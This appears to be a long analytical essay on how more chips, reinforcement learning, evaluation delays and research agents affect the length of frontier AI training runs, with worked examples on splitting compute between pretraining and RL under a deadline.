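Another method is to forecast a run's final score from its early curve and stop the run if the forecast is poor. If a team stops a 20-day run on day five, it can free the chips and start the next dependent run 15 days sooner. But early on, a run approaching a high ceiling slowly can look the same as one approaching a lower ceiling quickly. For example, the S-shaped ScaleRL curve, with a starting score of 30 percent and the fitted ceiling of 64.5 percent, reaches 37 percent after 5,000 GPU-hours. An imaginary run with a ceiling of 99 percent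 and a halfway point 50 percent later would reach 38 percent, and noise could easily hide the difference. After 100,000 GPU-hours, the scores would be 64 and 96 percent. Khatri and colleagues' forecast succeeded, but it used the first 50,000 GPU-hours, long after their run had passed its halfway point at about 11,000.

Pretraining results are also hard to forecast because the learning rate usually falls near the end of a run, which can reverse the ranking of two runs, as it did with the OLMo batch sizes. A forecast needs either earlier runs with the same schedule for comparison or a short trial in which the learning rate has already come down.

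Developers can also test a checkpoint while training continues, so the test adds no delay if the result is good. If the result is bad, they may have to go back to the checkpoint and lose the training done since then. With about 10,500 chips, as in Beam's RL run, an 11-hour round of testing puts roughly 115,000 chip-hours at risk. That risk is often reasonable, since the chips would otherwise stand idle or switch to other work.

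A checkpoint's results may not hold for the final model. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. Choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints adds another error. If 20 equally good checkpoints each have a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the highest score among them will be about 59 percent, purely by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new tasks corrects this, but that test can't start until the first round is finished.

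### What agents can take over

In November, OpenAI published a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", which estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded an estimated 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models.

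For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the increase could partly reflect better delegation.

Agents can remove much of the delay caused by people being asleep, busy or slow to write code. In the four-round example, an agent that scores each round in an hour and starts the next one immediately would finish in 36 hours instead of nearly four days. An agent that notices a crashed run at 2 a.m. can save the hours that would pass before somebody arrives. September's post also reports that agents are good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

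Longer chains of unattended work are less reliable. If every step had the 79 percent success rate of monitoring tasks, and failures were independent, an agent would complete four steps without help 39 percent of the time. At 46 percent per step, the figure would be about 4 percent. People can correct a failure only if they notice it, and a wrong conclusion that nobody catches could misdirect the next week of experiments.

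Choosing the next experiment is probably harder to hand over to AI than running it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models for METR on research tasks that call for judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI also criticized agents' research judgment. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier.

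Even an agent with excellent judgment has to wait for an eight-hour test attempt or a three-week training run to finish. It could shorten such waits by writing faster software or by finding an experiment that answers the same question in less time. But it could also lengthen the queue of results to check by proposing more improvements, and the checks that decide what goes into the next large run have to finish before that run starts.

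## How much ten times the chips would shorten a whole run

To shorten a whole run, a developer has to shorten pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and evaluation, and extra chips help some of these stages more than others. The example below starts with a 150-day run, with 80 days for pretraining, 50 for RL and 20 for evaluation. These inputs, and the splits within each stage, are illustrative and don't describe any particular model.

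Growing a cluster tenfold also takes time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer whose cluster grew at that rate would need two and a half years.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose pretraining starts at a quarter of the critical batch size, where it needs five times the minimum number of updates. The developer enlarges the batch in step with the cluster, so each update takes as long as before. With ten times the chips, the batch is 2.5 times the critical size and the run needs 1.4 times the minimum number of updates:

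80 days × 1.4 / 5 = 22.4 days

The minimum number of updates would take 16 days, however many chips were available. A quarter of the critical batch size is a plausible starting point. Beam trained at about 0.3 of the critical size and Trinity Large at about 0.9, according to the formula from Zhang and colleagues, converted to the definition of critical batch size used here.

In RL, 20 of the 50 days go to waiting for the longest rollouts. With ten times the chips, the other 30 days shrink to 3, so the stage takes 23 days. In evaluation, the longest test attempts and people's decisions take 12 of the 20 days. The other 8 shrink to 0.8, so the stage takes 12.8 days.

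If k is the number of chips as a multiple of the original cluster, the whole run takes

days = 48 + 102 / k

| Chips | Pretraining (days) | RL (days) | Evaluation (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 80 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 1 |
| 2 times | 48 | 35 | 16 | 99 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 22.4 | 23 | 12.8 | 58.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 times | 16.6 | 20.3 | 12.1 | 49 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 20 | 12 | 48 | 3.1 |

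Most of the time saved comes from the first few expansions. Doubling the original cluster saves 51 days, but doubling a cluster already ten times as large saves only five.

Pretraining in the faster run also uses 2.8 times as much compute and text, because the model learns less from each token when the batch is larger than the critical size. A developer without that much good text would have to repeat some of it, and models usually learn less from repeated text. The whole run occupies 3.9 times as many chip-days, although other work could use some of the chips during the waits.

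The example also leaves out the extra breakdowns that would come with more chips. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports losing 51 hours while pretraining a model with about a trillion weights on 8,192 chips. That was a tenth of the run, which therefore lasted about 21 days. Training was stopped for 14 of those hours, and the system spent another 6.5 repeating work after restarts. If ten times as many chips broke down ten times as often, and the developer got no better at recovering, these two losses would add about 8 days to the 22.4 days of pretraining in the example.

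### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Original cluster (days) | Ten times the chips (days) | Speed-up | Unlimited chips (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 58.2 | 2.6 | 48 |
| Pretraining starts at the critical batch size | 150 | 79.8 | 1.9 | 72 |
| Asynchronous RL | 132.5 | 40.7 | 3.3 | 30.5 |
| All rollouts twice as long | 200 | 81.2 | 2.5 | 68 |
| Each rollout generated twice as fast | 140 | 48.2 | 2.9 | 38 |

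A developer who already trains at the critical batch size gets much less from extra chips. Using ten times as many chips shortens pretraining only from 80 days to 44, and even unlimited chips can't shorten it below 40.

The estimate for asynchronous RL uses a staleness limit of eight updates, which reduces the 20-day wait to 2.5 days. It assumes the model learns as much from each update as before. It also adds the wait to the time for the rest of the RL work. An asynchronous system would do much of that work during the wait, so the true time could be a couple of days shorter.

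Doubling the length of every rollout barely changes the speed-up, because it doubles both the wait and the work that chips can share. The doubling still adds 23 days to the run on the larger cluster. If only the longest rollouts doubled in length, the speed-up would fall to 2.2.

Developers can avoid some of this wait by keeping rollouts short at first. Microsoft AI began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per rollout and doubled it in stages to 128,000 as the model improved. If some rollout always reached the limit, a synchronous run that made the same number of updates at each of the five limits would wait about 60 percent less than one that allowed 128,000 tokens throughout.

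Some ways of saving compute make the chain longer. Microsoft AI's system first makes 16 attempts at a problem, and starts 128 more only if the results show that the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. This saves compute, but a useful problem needs two rounds of rollouts, one after the other. In a synchronous system, that could nearly double the wait. Microsoft AI trains asynchronously, so work on other problems can continue during the wait.

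### Which stage to speed up next

On the original cluster, pretraining takes 53 percent of the time, RL 33 percent and evaluation 13 percent. With ten times the chips, the shares become 38, 40 and 22 percent, because extra chips can remove up to 64 of pretraining's 80 days, but only 30 of RL's 50 and 8 of evaluation's 20. RL becomes the longest stage at about 8.5 times the original number of chips.

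This affects where engineers should spend their time. Suppose they can make either each pretraining update or each generated token in RL 20 percent faster. Faster updates save 16 days on the original cluster but 4.5 days with ten times the chips. Faster tokens save 4 days on either cluster by shortening the wait for the longest rollouts. Faster tokens save more time than faster updates once the cluster has more than 16 times the original chips.

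Asynchronous RL cuts the RL stage to 5.5 days on the larger cluster. Pretraining then takes 55 percent of the shortened run and is again the main target for speedups.

A stage's share of the compute is a poor guide to these priorities. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a training run in which fine-tuning and the other stages after pretraining used about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6 percent. But those stages took around 10 of roughly 41 days, because they used far fewer chips and ran them at less than 10 percent of their peak speed.

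*Olmo 3* (2025) gives a similar example. The team took 56 days to train and evaluate its 32-billion-weight reasoning model, then continued RL for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1. The extension used about 12 percent as much chip time as the main pretraining phase, but made the whole effort 38 percent longer.

### Running stages at the same time

The worked example assumes that each stage waits for the one before it, but developers can overlap them.

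Microsoft AI can start RL before the final base model exists. It runs RL on an early checkpoint and saves about a million of the model's successful reasoning traces. When a newer base model is ready, Microsoft AI fine-tunes it on those traces and continues RL from there. Including traces from very early in RL lowered performance, and using only the last checkpoint's traces gave weaker results after RL resumed.

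Suppose the developer in the example assigns a fifth of the chips to early RL during the second half of pretraining. On the original cluster, this lengthens pretraining by 8 days and completes 14 days' worth of the later RL stage. On the cluster with ten times the chips, it lengthens pretraining by less than a day and completes 8 days' worth of the RL stage.

Some of that progress may not carry over to the finished base model. If only half does, the original cluster finishes a day later than it would have without the overlap, while the larger one still finishes 3 days sooner. Early RL therefore makes more sense for a developer with many chips, because pretraining far above the critical batch size slows only slightly when some of its chips are moved to RL.

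Several RL runs can also start from the same base model and run in parallel. Microsoft AI trained three specialists this way, one for science, math and competitive coding, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned one model on their traces and finished with a short RL run. If each specialist needed a third of the updates in the worked example, the wait for the longest rollouts would fall from 20 days to about 7. RL on the larger cluster would then take about 10 days instead of 23, plus the time to combine the models. This estimate is optimistic, because a specialist may need more than a third of the updates, and the models can't be combined until the slowest specialist finishes.

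The Olmo 3 team chose a learning rate for fine-tuning by testing four at once for 36 hours, each on 256 chips. Testing them one after another on all 1,024 chips would have taken at least as long, because four times the chips make a run at most four times as fast. The team then spent about 12 hours, a quarter of the two-day stage, evaluating and merging the results to decide what to use next.

Other evaluation doesn't have to hold up training. Microsoft AI had people probe successive versions of its model for safety failures in fifteen rounds throughout development, and used what they found in later training. If half of the 12.8 days of evaluation in the example ran during training, and early RL saved 3 days, the larger cluster would finish in about 49 days, compared with 48 days for unlimited chips without any overlap.

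### Faster chips instead of more chips

Faster generation hardware can shorten the wait for the longest rollout, which extra chips barely affect. Doubling the number of chips saves 51 days on the original cluster but only 5 days on a cluster ten times as large. Doubling the speed of each rollout saves 10 days on either cluster. The two options save the same amount of time on a cluster about five times the original size.

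However, hardware figures often describe throughput. Microsoft AI reports that MAIA-200, a chip designed by Microsoft, generates over 40 percent more tokens than Nvidia's GB200 for the same rack power. Higher throughput is useful for RL, where most chips generate text. In its largest RL job, Microsoft AI used 4,096 of 4,864 chips for generation and 768 for training.

A 40 percent gain in throughput is roughly equivalent to 40 percent more chips for generation. If all 30 days of RL work that chips can share were generation, the gain would save nearly 9 days on the original cluster but less than one on the larger cluster. The 20-day wait would shrink only if the new chip also generated each rollout faster, which throughput doesn't measure. Memory speed is a better guide, because generating a token mostly means reading the model's weights.

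A developer might not need to replace the whole cluster. A small group of faster chips could handle the longest rollouts while ordinary chips handled the rest. The scheduler would have to identify long rollouts early, as Seer does with its probes. The wait could not be shorter than the longest rollout left on the ordinary chips.

### How long a run is worth making

So far, developers have mostly used both longer runs and more chips to train better models. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). The estimate covers 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

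Epoch AI argues that this growth will eventually stop paying off. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed release date. Starting a month earlier adds a month of training, but commits the whole run to chips and methods that are a month older. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then

useful training ∝ length × e^(−g × length)

This is highest when the run lasts 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Adding the natural logarithms of these factors gives g = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year, so the longest worthwhile run is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the current growth rate, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

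The amount of useful training from a given budget falls fairly slowly on either side of the 8.6-month optimum. By the same formula, a one-year run gets 94 percent as much as an 8.6-month run, and a four-month run gets 80 percent. A developer can therefore have the model months sooner and lose a fairly modest amount of useful training.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship project with Epoch AI, tested an earlier version of the argument on 95 training runs. The longest had lasted six months, which was consistent with most of Epoch AI's limits at the time, but the data showed little sign that developers chose run lengths as the theory describes. The average run used chips that were two and a half years old. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, said they gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware.

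The post also questions two of the theory's assumptions. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually brings no better hardware. Chips also remain useful after a run ends, so buying them for a short run wastes less money than the theory implies. In a later comment on *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a member of Epoch AI still defended the argument as an upper limit, which seems the right way to use it, but accepted that other considerations affect how long developers train. Microsoft AI's method of moving RL progress to a newer base model weakens the argument further, because it lets a developer adopt better methods partway through a run.

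The next table compares the limit with three runs that developers disclosed in 2026, along with Olmo 3.1 from the end of 2025.

| Model | Chips for pretraining | Pretraining and midtraining | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 6,144 | 26 days | About 4 weeks of RL |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 8,192 | About 21 days for pretraining alone | Not stated |
| EngGPT2 | Up to 512 | 31 days | About 10 days |
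| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Up to 1,024 | 47 days | 30 days |

All the totals are far below nine months. But none of these models was among the largest of its time, so the totals aren't a direct test of Epoch AI's trend.

Only outside estimates are available for the length of the largest runs. If the trend reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, such runs should already take more than seven months. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) says outside estimates are usually three to four months. gw also infers a gap of only five to six months between OpenAI's pretraining of a model called Spud and of GPT-6.2 Astra. Two seven-month runs could not have been that close together without overlapping, though gw notes that successive runs may have overlapped. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that run lengths have fallen behind the trend.

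One possible reason is faster progress in training methods, which lowers the limit. If efficiency improved tenfold each year instead of threefold, the longest worthwhile run would be 4.6 months. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek-V4's larger base model with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, but a single comparison between two companies' methods isn't enough to estimate an annual rate.

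*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that prediction error on OpenAI's internal code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. That figure can't be used directly in Epoch AI's formula either, because extra compute also lowers the error. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from accumulated research and unused compute all at once. If so, the recent pace may not last, and the limit could still be close to 8.6 months.

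Once runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI expects developers either to accept slower growth in training compute or to add chips faster.

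## Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed budget and release date still has to decide how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). An early reasoning model used less than 4 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but some recent models have used more for RL. Two studies from 2026 estimate the best split, but both count only FLOP, and training with the split that is best by that measure can take too long.

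### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early test of how far RL alone could teach a model to reason. Khatri and colleagues note that its RL used 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. The RL run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining the base model took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which works out to about 54 days. RL took 15 percent as long as pretraining, a larger fraction than its share of compute, because it ran on a quarter as many chips.

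The share was already higher for Olmo 3. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that RL for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 96,000 chip-hours, or 9 percent of the 1.05 million used for its pretraining. Across all the Olmo 3 models, RL made up 8 percent of the chip time for the final runs, but 17 percent of the total when development is included. The team used about 11 times as much chip time on RL experiments as on the final RL runs, but only about twice as much on pretraining experiments as on the final pretraining runs.

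Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8 percent of that, training for 43.5 percent and grading for 12.7 percent. The model uses 42 billion weights per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the middle of the price and utilization ranges that Denain and Wu used for H800 chips, pretraining would have cost about $17 million, and RL would have cost 15 percent as much. At the ends of their ranges, RL would have cost 6 or 29 percent as much as pretraining.

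Other developers have gone much further. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said this was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Without a figure in FLOP or chip-hours, it's hard to know how literally to take "at pretraining scale".

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that post-training this coding model used more compute than pretraining its base model. Post-training can include work besides RL, so RL alone may not have used more than pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's *Composer* puts 85 percent of that model's compute in "additional training and RL", so RL's own share may be lower. Cursor also started from a base model that another company had paid for and wanted a model for one kind of work. A developer paying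 for both stages of a general model might divide its compute quite differently.

Reflection's Beam is a better guide to that case. Its four weeks of RL took about 294,000 chip-days, more than twice the 135,000 for the main pretraining phase. Assuming both stages used the same kind of chip, their FLOP were probably closer to equal, because RL uses chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's utilization ranges, 25 percent for pretraining and 12.5 percent for RL, each stage would have performed about half of the combined FLOP.

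| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 9% | Chip-hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | About 15% | Cost, partly estimated |
| Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" | Not stated |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Compute for all post-training |
| Beam | About 220% | Chip-days |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Compute, including additional training before RL |

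RL's share of training compute has clearly grown since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, predicts that it will keep growing. But the table mixes several units, and none of its figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The table also shows the splits developers chose, which may not have been the best ones.

### The best split in a chess experiment

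To find the best split, researchers have to train many models with different amounts of compute in each stage, which is far too expensive at frontier scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with small chess-playing models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Plenty of human chess games are available for pretraining, and a program can check every move.

They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 52 billion tokens of chess games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, and the vocabulary has 81. Fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. In each RL update, the models made eight attempts at each of 256 puzzles that had a single correct line of play. An attempt scored 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

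Shen and colleagues ran the RL experiments on four of the model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights). For each size, they started RL from checkpoints with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining, 36 combinations in all, and kept the fine-tuning method the same. This let them compare a long pretraining run followed by a little RL with a shorter one followed by more RL.

They counted 6 FLOP per weight for each token in pretraining and 10 for each token in RL. The 10 consist of 2 for generating the token, 2 for running it through a reference copy of the model, and 6 for training on it.

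When the compute budget was small, the best results came from using nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL improved a weak base model too little to make up for its poor start. RL's best share grew with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 percent for the model with 20 million weights.

That result is for pass@1, the share of puzzles a model solves in a single attempt. The pattern was different for pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. During RL, the smallest of the four models improved quickly at first and then slowly, while the larger ones barely changed and sometimes got slightly worse. More pretraining often raised their pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL.

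Changes in the models' move probabilities help explain the difference. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three choices, but also reinforced wrong moves. A developer whose users can check many attempts, for example by running tests on code, may therefore want more pretraining than one whose users rely on the first answer.

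### A formula that links the two stages

Shen and colleagues summarized the pass@1 results in a joint scaling law:

score after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the expected score at C_ref, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

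Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the token count. Model size had a smaller effect on this rate.

The researchers then combined the law with a formula for pretraining loss to predict the results of splits they had not tried. They searched 400 splits at each of 260 budgets, for 13 model sizes up to 2 billion weights. The best RL share rose from about 20 percent at the budget where the best model size was 50 million weights to 28 percent at the budget where it was 680 million.

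A simplified version shows what determines the share. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *a* points to the final score, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds *b*. The best split is then

RL share = b / (a + b)

whatever the budget. A share of 20 percent means that a tenfold increase is worth four times as much in pretraining as in RL, and a share of 28 percent means 2.6 times as much. In the chess models, extra pretraining brought diminishing returns, which lowered *a* and raised the best RL share.

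The joint law puts no ceiling on the score, so it can't hold for unlimited RL compute. It approximates the middle of ScaleRL's S-shaped curve, before the score nears its ceiling. If larger budgets bring RL close to that ceiling, following the law will put too much compute into RL.

Shen and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics. They saved 14 checkpoints, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and ran RL on about 25,000 problems. A lower loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and checkpoints with more pretraining again improved faster, which is evidence that both relationships hold outside chess. But Shen and colleagues didn't look for the best split in this test, so the evidence for a rising RL share comes only from chess. They warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models, which have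 far larger vocabularies and need knowledge of the world.

### A theoretical model in which the share later falls

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) simplifies each training stage enough to describe it with equations. In pretraining, a small network learns which directions in noisy data carry useful information. The next two stages, fine-tuning and RL, train a second network to make yes-or-no decisions from that information. In fine-tuning, the second network gets a label for every decision, though some labels are wrong. In RL, it makes six decisions in a row and is rewarded only if all six are correct.

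These rewards are rare at first. A network that guesses gets all six right about once in 64 tries, so RL begins with a long period of little progress. If fine-tuning raises its accuracy on each to 80 percent, it gets a reward about once in four tries. Patel and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model with 1 billion weights. After some fine-tuning on school math problems, it improved sooner in RL on them.

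They then calculated the best division of compute among pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. Pretraining took the largest share, while RL's share rose with the budget at first and then fell. Their explanation involves fine-tuning, which shortens the slow start of RL and improves the accuracy RL eventually reaches. For a given amount of pretraining, a larger budget for the other two stages shifted the best split towards fine-tuning, and more label errors shifted it back towards RL.

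Pretraining's share of compute depends partly on the assumption that pretraining takes 1,000 updates, each using the entire dataset. A different number of updates would change the compute pretraining needs and probably the shares. The networks also have a single layer, and the calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining good labels.

The two studies don't really conflict. Both found that the best share of compute for RL rises with the budget over some range, and only Patel and colleagues found that it falls at larger budgets. Their budgets are in the units of a stylized model, so we can't tell where the fall would begin for a real model. The chess experiment might have stopped before that point. It also kept fine-tuning fixed, so it couldn't show compute moving from RL to fine-tuning. Varying all three stages in chess models at larger budgets would test for the fall more directly.

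Developers may also do better by mixing the stages than by running them in sequence. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared six arrangements of midtraining followed by RL with runs that mixed midtraining data into the RL updates. The mixed runs were the most accurate on tests of generalization at almost all compute budgets. Mixing might also save time. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3's trainer chips were idle about 75 percent of the time during RL while they waited for rollouts. The chips could have processed ordinary text in those gaps.

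### Choosing a split under a deadline

Both studies measure compute in FLOP. Shen and colleagues note that equal numbers of FLOP can take different amounts of time, and they chose the unit to keep engineering differences out of the comparison. In their own experiments, the difference in time per FLOP was large. RL on the 50-million-weight model took about 160 hours of H200 chip time for 2,000 updates. If every attempt had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, the run would have used about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1 percent of what the chips could have performed in that time at peak speed. Pretraining at even 10 percent of peak speed would perform the same number of FLOP in a tenth of the time.

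A developer with a deadline therefore has two limits to meet. If C_pt and C_RL are the FLOP for each stage, and r_pt and r_RL are the FLOP each stage can perform per day, the problem is to maximize the final score subject to

C_pt + C_RL ≤ compute budget

C_pt / r_pt + C_RL / r_RL ≤ days available

This assumes that one stage follows the other. With plenty of time, the best split is the one at which an additional FLOP would raise the score equally in either stage. When time is the only limit, an additional day should raise it equally in either stage. The two are related by

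gain per day = gain per FLOP × FLOP per day

RL can therefore be the better use of a FLOP and the worse use of a day.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 units of compute. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 7 points to the model's score, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 3, so the best split by FLOP is 70 units for pretraining and 30 for RL. Pretraining uses 2 units a day, but RL uses only half a unit a day because much of the time goes to waiting for long rollouts to finish. The run would therefore take 35 + 60 = 95 days, but the deadline is 60 days away.

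| Plan | Pretraining | RL | Total days | Points below the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split by FLOP | 70 units, 35 days | 30 units, 60 days | 95 | – |
| Same split, scaled down | 44 units, 22 days | 19 units, 38 days | 60 | 2.0 |
| Full pretraining, then RL until the deadline | 70 units, 35 days | 12.5 units, 25 days | 60 | 1.1 |
| Best split under the deadline | 84 units, 42 days | 9 units, 18 days | 60 | 1.0 |

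Keeping the 70:30 split and shrinking both stages is the worst way to meet the deadline. Under that plan, an extra day of pretraining would add four times as much to the score as an extra day of RL. The best plan gives RL 30 percent of the days and about 10 percent of the FLOP, and leaves 7 units of compute unused. Stopping RL at the deadline does nearly as well.

In this example, faster pretraining leaves time for more RL. If extra chips double the speed of pretraining but don't speed up RL at all, the best plan is 80 units of pretraining in 20 days and 20 units of RL in 40 days. Its score is only 0.1 points below that of the best split without a deadline. Doubling the speed of RL instead gives the same 80:20 split and the same score.

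In practice, larger RL batches or an early start on RL would loosen the time limit.

The gain from a day of pretraining is harder to estimate because its full effect appears only after RL. A developer can read the recent gain from RL off the score curve, but would have to run RL from several base models to get a comparable figure for pretraining. If the joint law holds for large language models, developers could use pretraining loss to estimate that figure with less compute.

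### Will reinforcement learning take most of the compute anyway?

Some people who forecast AI progress expect RL to take most of the compute even if these calculations favour pretraining. One reason is that some skills are hard to learn from existing text. People rarely write down every step of a day's debugging, including the failed attempts, and no text records how a particular model should recover from its own mistakes. A model can practise these skills in RL, and as developers build more practice tasks, more skills become worth training this way. A developer might find that 5 percent is the best RL share for skills that either stage can teach, and still devote 70 percent of its compute to RL to teach the skills that are hard to learn from text.

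The other reason is a shortage of text. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, and one of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model has already trained on 48 trillion, including 22 trillion in a stage that mixed text with images, video and audio. Once good text runs out, RL could keep using more compute, because a model generates its own rollouts by attempting new tasks.

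The shortage of text seems to be the weaker reason. Developers can put more compute into pretraining without new text by training larger models, repeating data or adding images and audio, though with lower returns. RL also has a supply problem, because someone has to build tasks that a program or another model can score reliably.

A shortage in pretraining doesn't make RL any more productive either. RL may get little information from each FLOP, because a long rollout can end in a single score. By informal estimates, matching the gain from ten times as much pretraining takes about 30 to 1,000 times as much RL. These are guesses, but even the lower figure would make RL an inefficient substitute for skills that pretraining can teach.

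The argument from skills is stronger because it doesn't treat RL as a substitute. It gives a good reason to keep RL's share well above zero. Whether the share passes half depends on how many such skills are worth the compute they require, and on how much each one also benefits from a better base model. The chess results suggest that this benefit can be large. Cursor put most of Composer 2.5's compute into additional training and RL. It has announced that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

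Many of the skills that only RL can teach involve long tasks, which makes them slow to train. If longer rollouts halved the speed of RL in the deadline example, the best plan would still give RL 18 days, but it would use only 4.5 units of compute in that time instead of 9.

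## Whether longer tasks slow AI progress

If long tasks are slow to train on, and the tasks that people want models to learn keep getting longer, AI progress ought to slow down. The argument has four steps:

1. Many of the useful tasks that models can't yet do are longer than the ones they can.
2. A longer attempt takes more time and compute before it earns a reward, so a model learns less per day and per FLOP.
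3. Experiments that depend on earlier results also take longer.
4. Progress therefore slows, unless something else improves fast enough to make up for it.

The rollout floor and the waits between dependent experiments support steps 2 and 3. The dispute is mostly about step 4.

### Brown on waiting and Ord on information

According to Epoch AI, Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's early reasoning models, said on the podcast Latent Space that experiments are easy to repeat when a model answers instantly and much harder when it takes three hours. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they need many of the results before they can choose the next ones. Brown called this "the strongest case for long timelines", meaning a late arrival of very capable AI. If each experiment depends on the one before, a hundred experiments take 12.5 days at three hours each and nearly two years at a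 week each.

The philosopher Toby Ord looked at learning per unit of compute. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) sets out the calculation. Late in pretraining, each token gives a model roughly 3 bits of new information. In RL, an attempt that simply succeeds or fails gives at most one bit, however long it is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

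information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result contains one bit of information when the model has a 50% chance of success, and only 0.08 bits when it has a 99% chance. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million output tokens for software tasks at the edge of its ability. Training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million generated tokens, around a millionth of what pretraining offers.

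That is a ceiling on what a model can learn. Ord notes that partial marks can carry more than one bit, and that a bit about how to finish a task may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a forum comment.

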